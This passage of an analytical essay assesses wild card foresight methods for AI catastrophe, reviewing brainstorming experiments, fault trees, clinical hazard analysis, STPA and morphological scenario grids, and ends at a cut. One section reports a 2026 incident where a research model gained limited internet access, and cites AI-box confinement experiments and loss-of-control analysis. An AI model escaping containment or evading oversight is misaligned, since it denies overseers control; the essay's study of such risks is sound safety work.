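Only the two oldest of the five lists include a pandemic, and one or two people wrote each. The two large, publicly funded projects, with hundreds of contributors, have no pandemic in their published cards. Five lists are far too few to show that small teams do better, and the large projects had narrower briefs, transport in one case and research policy in the other. But the result counts against the idea that more participants and more procedure will automatically fill obvious gaps.

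### How much is a hit worth?

The entry "World financial crash" in a catalogue is weak evidence of foresight, even after 2008, because large crashes recur. American share prices fell by nearly half between 2000 and 2002 and by more than half between 2007 and 2009, so a card about a stock-market crash had two chances to come true within ten years of Petersen's book. Anyone who listed an undated crash in 1920, 1970 or 1995 could also have claimed a success.

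Hindsight makes such successes easier to find. Someone who already knows what happened will search the list for the nearest card and tend to overlook the differences. One of iKNOW's cards describes a major EU state electing a "neo fascist or anti-Islam leader", perhaps through a coalition. In 2022 Giorgia Meloni, whose party has its roots in a neo-fascist movement, became prime minister of Italy at the head of a coalition. Meloni rejects the label. Scorers would disagree about whether the card was a hit, and their politics might well decide their answers.

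Vague cards cause the same trouble even when politics isn't involved. CORDIS's *Preparing for the unknown*, a short account of iKNOW for the public, gives severe flooding in Europe as an example of the futures the project considered. Floods killed more than 200 people in Germany and Belgium in 2021, which seems to be a hit, but the Elbe and the Danube had also flooded disastrously in 2002, before the project began. Checking an old list against the years before it was written, as well as the years after, helps guard against this problem. If both periods produce about as many hits, the list describes the kinds of events that happen anyway and shows no special foresight.

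The length of the list matters too. Suppose a project writes 1,000 wild cards and each has a 2% chance of happening within fifteen years. The expected number of hits is

1,000 × 0.02 = 20

even if the team has no more insight than anyone else. If a generous scorer also accepts near misses, and each card has a further 3% chance of producing one, the expected number rises to 50. The project could then fill a brochure with its successes without mentioning the other 950 cards.

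Counting those 950 cards as false alarms is necessary to tell whether 20 hits is more than chance would give. No single card is wrong just because its event didn't happen, since the team said from the start that each event was improbable.

iKNOW's documents make even the total hard to establish. They mention more than a thousand items, of which 120 received a full analysis. CORDIS then refers to 44 "possible future scenarios", while the project's own closing summary, iKnow (2011), has 44 research recommendations. A hit rate calculated from 44 would look very different from one calculated from a thousand.

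A few of the printed cards are easier to score because they have dates. In one, supermarkets take over most financial services in 2015. In others, half of the world's largest companies vanish within five years, and most of the EU's public health systems pass into private hands in 2016 and 2017. The dates have now passed for seven cards, including one about the winter solstice of 2012 that draws on the Mayan calendar, and nothing recognisable as any of them happened. This is weak evidence about the method, because if each event had a 2% chance, there would be about an 87% chance that none of the seven would happen (0.98⁷ ≈ 0.87).

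A proper score would need both the share of cards that came true and the share of important surprises that appeared on the list. Suppose 40 important surprises happen in fifteen years, and a team with 1,000 cards foresees 20 of them while a team with 20 cards foresees 4. The long list has a lower share of cards that came true (2% against 20%) but includes more of the surprises (half against a tenth). An agency with a large monitoring staff might prefer the long list, while a minister who can spare one afternoon would be better off with the short one.

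iKNOW's printed cards cover later surprises poorly. Many Europeans would count Britain's vote to leave the EU, COVID-19, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the arrival of capable chatbots among the surprises of the following years. No card names any of the first three, though one about small nuclear reactors mentions a halt in Russian energy supplies. The brain-reading software partly matches the fourth. Choosing these events afterwards is a kind of hindsight, so a serious backtest would take them from a list that someone else drew up for another purpose.

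Several of the near misses have the right consequence but the wrong cause, as with the fall in travel and the software that drafts text. These matches are weak evidence that wild card exercises are good at foreseeing consequences, because there are far fewer consequences than causes. A virus, a war, a fuel shortage, a volcano or a cyberattack could each empty the airports, so a card predicting empty airports could come true in many ways. The lists were weakest on causes, which a team needs to know to prevent an event.

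### Two AI events from 2026

Two recent AI events allow a small backtest. Neither was a catastrophe, but both involved steps that could be part of a failure pathway.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

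The title in the wild card catalogues that comes closest to describing broken encryption is the Steinmüllers' "There's nothing more secret on the net", but it could equally describe mass surveillance or stolen databases. iKNOW's "World without secrets" is about sensors and cameras. RACE2050 describes people giving up networked systems because of cyberattacks but doesn't mention cryptography. A strict scorer would not count any of the three as a prediction of broken encryption.

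AI risk lists do better, though only at the level of headings. Company safety frameworks and the MIT repository both cover cyberattacks, but that heading also includes threats like automated hacking of badly protected computers, which organisations can prevent by installing updates. To deal with a flaw in the mathematics, an organisation has to replace the algorithm everywhere it is in use.

Cryptographers had foreseen that consequence for decades, but expected quantum computers to cause it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, so replacements already existed when AI systems found weaknesses by other means. This was partly luck, because the new standards also depend on mathematical problems, and the weaknesses could have been in those.

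In the other event, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026), the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

None of the wild card lists has anything like it, though specialists were discussing the general danger before most of those lists appeared. In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky ran "AI box" experiments, in which one person played an AI confined to a sealed computer and tried to persuade another to let it out. In 2014, the year of the RACE2050 survey, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* examined ways of confining an AI. Most company frameworks now cover loss of control.

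The comparison is somewhat unfair to the wild card exercises, which had to cover topics from fisheries to space travel, while Yudkowsky and Bostrom could spend years on a single subject. Even so, an AI company looking for neglected dangers in 2011 would have learned more from a few specialists' essays than from iKNOW's printed cards. AI researchers already had categories for both events, so neither is an example of a pathway that experts had overlooked and a wild card exercise could have found.

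The repository did contain one useful hint. Its grid of causes has the fewest entries for harm before deployment, and OpenAI's model was still inside the company. No one can know whether a team that looked there would have thought of this incident.

### Forecasts that were too slow

A wild card has to seem improbable to most people, so when people misjudge probabilities, they misclassify events. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. The public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

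Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94% by September.

Suppose a workshop in 2025 had considered a card that read "AI solves nine in ten FrontierMath problems by the end of next year". A participant who expected a score of about 32% would probably have called it a wild card, and one who expected less progress might have called it absurd. AI reached that score three months before the deadline. A card about a catastrophe that required such abilities would have seemed just as unlikely, and the workshop might have dropped it during selection for that reason.

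Todd's results also make the choice of panel more important. A workshop of officials and generalist forecasters would probably have judged too many AI developments improbable, while one of company executives would have judged slightly too few improbable. The executives' better record may not last, since people who sell AI have reasons to predict rapid progress whether or not it is coming.

These errors are limited evidence. Revenue and benchmark scores both rise when models improve quickly, so several misses in the same direction may come from a single mistake about the pace of progress. Most catastrophes also require more than a capable model. With faster progress, a model could help design a pathogen sooner, but somebody would still have to make and release it. The slow handover of decisions to AI depends at least as much on how quickly institutions change, which Todd's scores don't measure.

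Asking for a separate likelihood in each period, as in RACE2050, would help with this problem, but RACE2050's periods of about ten years are too long for AI. A team could ask about the next six months, year and three years instead. It could repeat the questions twice a year and bring back any card it had rejected only because the necessary capability seemed far away.

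## Do structured methods find more possibilities than experts brainstorming?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of a wild card method with expert brainstorming. Such a trial would randomly divide similar experts into teams, give every team the same question and number of hours, and let only half of them use the method. Judges who didn't know which teams had used it would then count the distinct possibilities each team found. RACE2050 and iKNOW don't provide this comparison because neither had a second panel working on the same brief without the method.

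The difference between structured methods and brainstorming is also partly one of degree, since many wild card exercises, such as RACE2050, include brainstorming. A former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory recommends regular "disciplined brainstorming" in the National Academies' *Futures Thinking and Forecasting Technology Surprise* (2026), part of a report for the US Army. That term could equally describe a wild card workshop or a well-run brainstorm.

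Examining what each part of these procedures does is more useful than judging each procedure as a whole. Psychologists and safety researchers have tested several of the parts separately, though mostly on students and hospital staff.

Foresight researchers acknowledge that the evidence for their methods is thin. *Methodologies in Futures Studies and Foresight* (Hines, 2025) describes a young discipline that has relied heavily on practitioners. *The science of success* (University of Twente, 2018), which reports a student experiment on business strategy, criticizes studies of scenario analysis for relying on anecdotes and leaving several of the method's core premises untested. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) argues that the pandemic made the need for evidence more pressing. The field also lacks an agreed way to judge scenarios.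 *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method* (Curnin, Brooks and Brooks, 2025) finds little research on how to tell a good scenario from a bad one and proposes its own criteria.

Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how well a method works. In *Using scenarios to forecast outcomes of a refugee crisis* (Wicke, 2019), forty Turkish students brainstormed what might follow if Turkey closed its border to Syrian refugees. Raters judged over half of their scenarios to be high quality, and 45% of the forecasts in the students' first scenarios were accurate. The study's abstract mentions no group that used a different method on the same question.

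### Talking together and working alone

Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, gave it four rules: produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on other people's, and don't criticise. He claimed the average person can think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

Psychologists test group brainstorming by comparing a group that talks with the same number of people working separately. They pool the separate lists and count any repeated idea once. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. In 18 of them, the people working separately produced more ideas. The other four, which all used pairs, found no difference.

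Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find out why. In one, 48 German schoolboys had fifteen minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers". When the boys expected their individual results to be compared, groups of four that talked produced 32 different ideas, while four boys working separately produced 84 in total. Raters scored the ideas for originality and feasibility, and found 3 good ideas per talking group and 13 per four boys working separately. The average quality of the ideas was about the same in both conditions. Each figure is an average over only three groups, but the gap in the number of ideas is very large.

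Three possible causes were that people in a group may get lazy because they can leave the work to others, that they may fear what the rest of the group will think, and that only one person can speak at a time. To isolate the effect of waiting to speak, Diehl and Stroebe put students in separate rooms with microphones and asked them for ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Lights in each room showed when somebody else was talking, and some of the students had to wait until the lights went out before speaking.

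| How the four students worked | Average number of different ideas |
|---|---|
| Talking in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, waiting their turn, hearing one another | 38 |
| Separate rooms, waiting their turn, hearing nothing | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | 103 |
| Separate rooms, no lights | 106 |

Having to wait to speak roughly halved the number of ideas, even when the students couldn't hear anyone else. The students had time to spare, since talk filled only 73% of the session in the ordinary groups. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in mind at once, so someone waiting to speak stops developing new ones.

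Later work supports this result. Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991) combined the existing studies in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* and found that talking groups did worse than people working separately on both quantity and quality. The loss was greater in larger groups and when people spoke their ideas into a recorder instead of writing them down. Stroebe and Diehl reviewed attempts to fix the problem and concluded that even the most successful only brought group members up to the level they would have reached alone. Offner (1996), for example, found that groups with a facilitator did about as well as people working separately, while flip charts and pauses made no important difference.

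These experiments are evidence against face-to-face group brainstorming, but they don't support wild card typologies. The people who worked alone followed the same four rules as the groups and had no typology.

Wild card exercises often collect ideas through questionnaires and individual interviews. If a panel of AI researchers each filled in a wild card questionnaire alone and found more failure pathways than a panel that talked for two hours, the whole advantage might come from working alone rather than from the wild card method. A fair trial would need a third set of teams whose members write alone, without the method, and then pool their lists.

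### How much people leave out

People working alone don't have to wait their turn to speak, but they still miss a great deal. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) measured how much by asking people to list their objectives for an important decision of their own. The participants then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of about thirty and marked which of those they had already written.

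In the first study, 62 business students considered the choice of a business school. They ticked 13.6 objectives on average but had thought of only 6.0 of them. More time didn't help much. In another study, 28 students choosing a summer internship had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through, and still missed 7.9 of their 14.8 objectives. They rated the importance of the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed.

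A master list might persuade people to tick objectives they don't care about. To check for careless answers, Bond and colleagues added a made-up objective about mentoring other employees to the importance ratings. It scored 2.9, so the students weren't rating everything highly.

Charles Gettys and colleagues reported a similar failure in 1987. People asked to propose actions for practical problems left out many of the good ones.

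Experience and motivation don't prevent omissions either. In the 1990s Keeney interviewed twelve senior people at a software company that the disk-drive maker Seagate was assembling from smaller firms. He spent an hour with each, prompted them for objectives using categories such as customers, shareholders and society, and invited them to revise their lists afterwards. The combined list had 39 objectives. The average executive had mentioned 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had mentioned more than half. Even these shares are probably too high, because the combined list leaves out anything that all twelve overlooked.

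The twelve Seagate lists together were far more complete than any one of them, which suggests that pooling lists can help. But pooling helps only if the entries are kept in the later selection.

A student who sees "helps me develop my leadership skills" on a list of objectives knows at once whether it matters to her, but an AI researcher can't judge an unfamiliar failure pathway by introspection, and may dismiss a real danger or accept an imaginary one. The experiments therefore show that people fail to recall things they already know. They don't measure how often experts miss things that nobody knows yet, which is the harder part of the problem.

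### Prompts, headings and a second attempt

The closest thing to a test of wild card categories comes from the same researchers. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) examined why people miss so many objectives and tried several ways to help them find more.

When Bond and colleagues asked students to explain their own omissions, 49% of those who gave a usable answer blamed thinking too narrowly and 36% blamed thinking too shallowly. Typologies help with narrow thinking, so it matters whether that is the real problem. The researchers tried to confirm that it was by sorting the objectives from their earlier studies into four categories and ranking the categories for each person by how many objectives that person had listed in each. In the first study, people averaged 2.6 objectives in their fullest category and 0.6 in their emptiest. The researchers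 considered this strong evidence of narrow thinking.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because this kind of ranking always produces a fullest and an emptiest category. If six objectives fall at random into four equally likely categories, the fullest will hold about 2.8 on average and the emptiest about 0.4. The real lists were no more uneven than this random sorting would produce.

In one experiment, 158 business students listed their objectives for choosing a business school. Some had no help, some saw four examples at the top of the page, and some listed their objectives under five headings such as "professional benefits" and "personal costs".

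| Help given | Objectives listed | Objectives missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Five headings | 12.7 | 7.9 |
| Four examples | 10.5 (adjusted for the free examples) | 10.8 |

The headings made the lists more than a third longer but no more complete. Students who were given headings seem to have divided the same concerns into narrower items. A team that measured only the length of its list would wrongly conclude that the headings had helped.

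The examples did harm, possibly because three of the four were about reputation or ranking and kept the students' attention on those topics. A more varied set might have done less harm, but an organiser who opens an AI workshop with examples of a rogue superintelligence and an engineered virus also risks narrowing participants' attention.

In another experiment, 295 business students listed their objectives for an internship, averaging 6.4 each, and then tried to add more. The instruction they received strongly affected what they added.

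| Instruction for the second attempt | Average number added |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.6 |
| A warning that people usually miss more than half, then add any | 2.8 |
| The warning, then add at least three | 3.1 |
| The warning, then add at least six | 3.9 |
| The warning, then add at least nine | 4.9 |
| The warning, then add any under four headings | 3.6 |

The students rated their additions as highly as their first entries, so the additions weren't padding. Most of the improvement came from the warning. The headings added a little more, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Students given a target of nine reached only about half of it, but they added more than anyone else.

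Organisers with small budgets can still warn a panel that it is likely to miss possibilities, because a warning needs no typology. Nobody knows what share of AI failure pathways a panel typically misses, so an honest warning can't give that figure. An organiser could instead tell the panel that the average document in the MIT repository covers 8 of its 24 subdomains.

Bond and colleagues recommend that people first list what they can without help, then try to double the list, and only then look at categories or a ready-made template. Groups should meet once every member has done this. Many wild card exercises start with the categories instead.

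### What a diagram hides

Categories can also make people overconfident about what lies outside them. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees* (2012, a reprint of a 1978 paper) with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their tree showed why a car might not start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems".

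Some people saw the whole tree and estimated how many failures in a hundred belonged to each branch. Others did the same with a tree that was missing three branches. Failures from those branches could still happen, so the second group should have counted them all under "all other problems".

When branches were removed from a fault tree of reasons a car won't start, people moved only a small part of the missing failures to "all other problems." One version left out the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Judging by the answers of people who saw the full tree, "all other problems" should have risen from about 8 failures in a hundred to about 47. People who saw the pruned tree put it at 14. Experienced mechanics did better, but even they increased the category by only about half as much as they should have.

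In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) examined three possible explanations. People may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may trust the tree to include everything important. More prompts would address the first problem and clearer labels the second. For the third, the organiser would need to admit that the tree is incomplete.

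The hospital planners could make the same mistake. If their diagram of purchasing failures has branches for breakdowns, attacks and bad data, the misread recall belongs under "other", and the planners will probably give "other" only a few per cent. To check for this, they could give different people different versions of the diagram, some with a large branch removed. If the share for "other" hardly changes when the branch is missing, a low figure doesn't show that the diagram is nearly complete.

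The experiment shows that a diagram with a tidy set of branches can stop experts from noticing that something large is missing. It can't show that a diagram reduces the number of ideas, because it measured probability estimates and didn't ask anyone to invent new causes.

### Two hazard methods in one clinic

Safety engineers have the most experience with structured searches for things that could go wrong. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two safety engineering methods in a London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each method had its own workshop with five staff: three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. The same facilitators ran both workshops on the same day, using the same diagram of the service's tasks.

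In the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), the facilitators went through the diagram asking what would happen if a step went wrong, for example if nobody obtained the list of patients. In Healthcare Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (HFMEA), the group worked out how each step could fail and why, scored every failure for likelihood and severity, and decided which ones needed further analysis.

| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
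|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Hazards found | 61 | 72 |
| Fully matched in the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Missing from the other list | 33 | 42 |

More than half of the hazards on each list did not appear on the other. The HFMEA group gave its highest risk rating to 12 of the hazards it wanted to analyse further, and none of these had a full match on the SWIFT group's list. Potts and colleagues used capture-recapture to estimate that the service had about 190 hazards, of which the two workshops together had found roughly 110.

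HFMEA found more hazards and more serious ones, but its workshop lasted three times as long. Part of that time went on scoring and analysis, so we can't tell from the totals which method finds hazards more efficiently. The two workshops also had different participants, five in each. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two teams applied the same method to the same process and found few of the same risks. The small overlap between the London workshops' findings could therefore come from the people as much as from the method, and we can't separate the two effects with only one workshop of each kind.

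The staff's opinions don't settle the question either. Potts and colleagues write that only the HFMEA group thought its workshop had found new hazards, but in the paper's table of answers, all five SWIFT participants agreed that theirs had too.

The problems both workshops missed are more revealing. Earlier investigations had identified communication with other services, particularly family doctors, as a major problem, but it was almost absent from both lists because the diagram covered only the tasks under the service's direct control. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the service takes blood samples, or the possibility that a patient's paper record might differ from the electronic one.

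In the HFMEA workshop, someone raised the danger that patients might not understand their treatment. The group "parked" the point because it didn't fit the procedure, so it never reached the final list.

An AI company could easily repeat the mistake. A diagram of how it trains, tests and releases a model would cover everything the company controls but leave out the hundreds of other organisations that come to depend on the same model. The exercise would then exclude the shared fault from the start. Potts and colleagues recommend keeping a record of points that seem out of scope and regularly reviewing whether the scope should change.

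The trial had no group that only brainstormed, so it can't show whether either method finds more possibilities than brainstorming. But its results undermine the idea that a systematic procedure gives a complete list.

### Lessons from intelligence work

Intelligence agencies adopted their own structured techniques largely to stop analysts from settling too early on one explanation. The best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which an analyst lists the possible explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them and rejects the explanations that fit worst.

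Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel reported a rare randomised test of the technique in 2019. They gave fifty intelligence analysts a problem for which the researchers knew the correct probabilities, and had half use the technique. Those analysts didn't follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

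That result is about how analysts weigh explanations they already have, so it provides little evidence about whether structure helps people think of new ones. A 2016 pilot study by RAND, an American research institute, is more relevant. It found that intelligence reports that used structured techniques typically covered a wider range of outcomes than other reports on the same subjects. But nobody assigned the techniques at random, so analysts who already expected several outcomes may have been more inclined to use a technique designed for exploring them.

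Dhami and colleagues' result is still a reason for caution about wild card trials. If trained professionals skip steps, a trial can measure only what each team did, which may differ a good deal from the method in the handbook. Observers would need to record which steps each team completed.

### Dropping the demand for plausibility

Some foresight researchers think the main obstacle is requiring scenarios to be plausible. In *Three experiments*, Ilmola and Rovenskaya (2016) tried three methods for situations in which people don't know what they don't know: structural scenarios, shock scenarios combined with a portfolio of actions, and computer models of many interacting agents. They concluded that planners have to demand less plausibility and concentrate on futures that seem improbable. They write that this challenges existing perceptions and multiplies the number of mental models of the future.

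The paper's abstract mentions no control group, and "experiment" there seems to mean a trial run of a new method. Without a comparison, the conclusion is partly true by construction, because any group that accepts ideas it would otherwise have rejected will end up with more ideas. Someone would have to assess the extra ideas to find out whether they include a danger worth preparing for.

The same advice appears outside foresight. Osborn's rules for brainstorming already told people to welcome wild ideas and hold back criticism. In this respect, a good brainstorm and a wild card exercise both differ from an ordinary expert meeting, where a specialist may not want to look foolish.

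Diehl and Stroebe give better evidence for relaxing the standard, at least while people are still producing ideas. In their second experiment, 36 psychology students worked alone on topics such as better television and economic growth. Some believed that judges behind a one-way mirror were rating their ideas for quality and originality, and others believed that a recording would go to psychology classes. Students who felt unobserved produced about 47 ideas per topic, while the two observed groups each produced about 26.

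A follow-up with 64 students suggests that judges are less likely to suppress ideas if they assess a group's work as a whole. Observation reduced output when the students expected the researchers to compare individuals, but made hardly any difference when they expected a score for the pooled work of four people. An AI company could tell its staff that a panel will assess one combined list with no names on it. An engineer with an odd worry about the company's main product would then have less reason to keep quiet.

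The organisers still have to judge the entries at some point, or they will have hundreds of them and no idea which deserve attention. But screening out entries too early is especially harmful in AI, where forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how soon a capability would arrive.

### What would carry over to AI?

The brainstorming experiments mostly count ideas. Diehl and Stroebe stopped rating quality after their first experiment because the number of good ideas correlated strongly with the total (0.82). Relying on counts was reasonable for suggestions about guest workers, but it is riskier for AI catastrophes, where the aim is to find a few unusual pathways among many familiar ones.

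A longer list helps with this only if the extra entries are as varied as the rest. If one idea in fifty is a pathway nobody has written down, and the ideas are independent draws, a list of 50 has a 64% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) and a list of 100 has an 87% chance. But if the second fifty are variants of the first, as the students' extra entries under headings seem to have been, the chance stays at 64%. A trial should therefore report the number of entries, the number of distinct pathways after merging variants, and the number of pathways that published lists lack and specialists consider worth investigating.

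Discussion may also be more useful for AI scenarios than for the students' topics, because AI scenarios can require combining different people's knowledge. Any of the Tübingen students could think of ways to improve relations with guest workers, so group members had little to teach one another. Coming up with the misread drug recall takes somebody who knows that many purchasing agents share a model and somebody who knows how quickly a ward runs out of antibiotics. Either person would be unlikely to think of it alone. The experiments don't rule out a benefit from discussion among people with different knowledge, so a sensible workshop would have people write down their ideas first and then meet to combine them.

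The evidence is strongest for changes that take little effort. Writing before talking, a second attempt with an honest warning, and separate lists from people with different jobs all have some support, though none is specific to wild cards. The case for typologies is weaker. Students given headings wrote longer but still incomplete lists, and the fault tree and the London clinic both show how gaps in a framework can go unnoticed. A defender of typologies could fairly reply that five headings about a business school are a poor imitation of a scheme designed to expose blind spots, and that nobody has tested such a scheme.

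A proper test would need many specialists. Diehl and Stroebe needed only three groups per condition because the effect was so large. Giving a typology to people who write alone is likely to have a smaller effect. If teams of four find 20 distinct pathways on average, with a standard deviation of 6, an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 5 requires about 23 teams per condition. Three conditions (talking, writing alone, and writing alone with the wild card method) would take 276 specialists. RACE2050 surveyed 281 experts, so recruiting that many is conceivable, though a workshop takes much more of their time than a questionnaire.

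## What has structured scenario generation found when applied to AI?

Nobody has run that trial, but researchers have tried several structured methods on AI. These exercises had no comparison group, so they can't establish whether structured methods work better than brainstorming. Their results can still show whether any method produced a failure pathway missing from earlier published lists, which is the main thing a wild card method would have to do.

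Structured scenario exercises about AI are fairly recent. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) noted that several books had explored futures with very advanced AI, but that few such efforts had used rigorous methods from futures studies.

### Wild cards that mention AI

Some recent wild card lists leave out AI failures. The Strategist, for example, lists five technological shocks for planners to consider: a solar flare that wipes out satellite communications, nearly limitless fusion power, quantum computers that break encryption, a large accident in synthetic biology, and a chain of collisions in orbit that destroys all satellites.

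*From Humanoid Soldiers to an IRGC Coup* (2025), a list of five scenarios for 2026 from the consultancy Wikistrat, includes two that involve AI or automation. In one, China sends humanoid robots into battle, and in the other, workers in the American Rust Belt revolt against automation.

Avin (2024) suggests in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that robots come up so often because storytellers like to give AI a body, which audiences find easier to picture. This draws attention away from less visible forms of AI, such as algorithms and networks. The humanoid soldiers and iKNOW's robot companions fit this pattern. The misread drug recall is harder to picture because all anyone would see is a screen that looks normal.

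A better test would be an exercise devoted entirely to AI catastrophe that followed the wild card procedure from assumptions to signals. No such exercise is well known, but a government foresight unit or the Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, may have run one.

In spring 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office held a related one-day scenario exercise with people from government, universities and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes the findings as preliminary and recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, which it considers increasingly plausible. This recommendation is about how seriously officials should take certain scenarios, and it doesn't depend on anyone having found a new one.

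### Looking for unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, treats accidents as failures of control. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes its four stages:

1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to each part of the system. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent.
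3. Ask how each command could become unsafe.
4. Develop loss scenarios that explain why an unsafe command might occur.

The third stage uses a fixed set of prompts. The hospital planners could apply them to a single command, "cancel this order":

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The agent keeps buying a contaminated batch |
| Giving it causes harm | The agent cancels every order for a safe antibiotic |
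| The timing or order is wrong | The agent cancels the old drug before the substitute arrives |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The agent keeps blocking the drug after the regulator corrects the notice |

The misread recall is in the second row. The planners would have found it without being especially imaginative, if somebody had put the purchasing agents in the diagram. A system with 20 commands would give them 80 such prompts to work through, many of which would never come up in a free discussion.

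STPA can also reveal dangers that involve no fault. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a control loop can produce a loss even when every component works properly, because of the surrounding conditions. Suppose each hospital's agent doubles its order whenever it forecasts a shortage. A minor delay at one factory prompts thirty agents to double their orders on the same morning, emptying the warehouse. A search for malfunctions would miss this danger because each agent did what its designers wanted.

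The results for frontier AI are less novel. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) identifies eight hazards and restates each as a constraint that the system must satisfy. For example, the hazard of a powerful model running under safeguards suited to a weaker one becomes the constraint that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy.

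Researchers already knew about this danger, and it is the reason many company frameworks require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability. But the words "actual" and "always" raise useful questions, such as whether a company's tests missed an ability or its engineers gave the model new tools after the tests ended. Here STPA adds detail to a known pathway, and it is hard to find a pathway in this work that earlier lists lacked.

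The method also depends heavily on its first two stages. An incomplete diagram would hide dangers from an STPA team, as it did in the London clinic. The slow handover of decisions is harder still to detect with STPA, because every step may be a properly authorised command. Analysts will look for this danger only if they have already included a gradual decline in human influence in their list of losses.

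### Combining factors

Morphological analysis starts from uncertain factors instead of commands. A team lists the factors that matter, gives each a few possible values, considers every combination and removes those that make no sense. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used it in *Advanced AI* to write five scenarios for policymakers. Their employer, a European think tank called the Centre for Future Generations, has published an unusually frank account of the steps.

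The team started with 25 factors and kept nine that seemed fairly independent of one another. Each was a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can at least triple the speed of AI research, whether anyone knows how to give very capable systems their developers' goals, or whether the United States leads China by less than a year. The nine factors have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations.

The account gives four rules for removing combinations. The team dropped worlds with no reliable alignment method and no automated AI research, because it thought alignment mattered less if AI stayed weaker. It dropped arms races without automated research as unrealistic. It also dropped worlds that combined a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead and no international treaty, which it considered inconsistent. The fourth rule covered two factors, open-weight models (which anyone can download) and guardrails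 against misuse, and removed one of their four combinations.

Applied together, these rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team then used its own judgement to group these into about ten narratives.

The fourth rule eliminated a quarter of the grid by excluding worlds in which powerful open-weight models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale. The Centre for Future Generations says it did not consider these worlds unlikely. It left them out because misuse was more relevant to policymakers and it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. The exclusion would worry anyone looking for neglected dangers, because these worlds are a very good place to look for the shared fault. Hospitals, banks and power companies might all adopt the same free model because it seemed safe.

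The choice of factors had a similar effect. The team classed rapid uptake of AI and job losses as consequences of other factors and left both out of the final nine. Those two were the factors most closely related to people's dependence on AI, so the slow handover had no obvious place in the grid.

Two endings added to the scenarios came from outside the grid. The team had assumed an arms race would end in acute conflict, but some of its 20 outside experts suggested a long rivalry without war, which became a second ending. The success of DeepSeek and other Chinese developers led the team to add another ending, in which AI development is spread more widely. The grid may have helped indirectly by giving the experts specific scenarios to disagree with.

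The explanations of the nine factors already mention the main dangers: misuse that kills millions, misaligned AI, and war between the United States and China. Morphological analysis showed how these dangers might combine, which helps a government choose policies, but the published account doesn't identify a pathway that was new to the field.

A larger grid may not help find neglected scenarios. Kyle Kilian and two colleagues (2023) used 14 factors with 47 possible values in total, which gave 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts about the factors and used a computer to find four clusters in the answers. Clustering is a practical way to handle millions of combinations, but a pathway that experts have overlooked is unlikely to be in the middle of a cluster of their forecasts.

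### Role-play and tests of strategy

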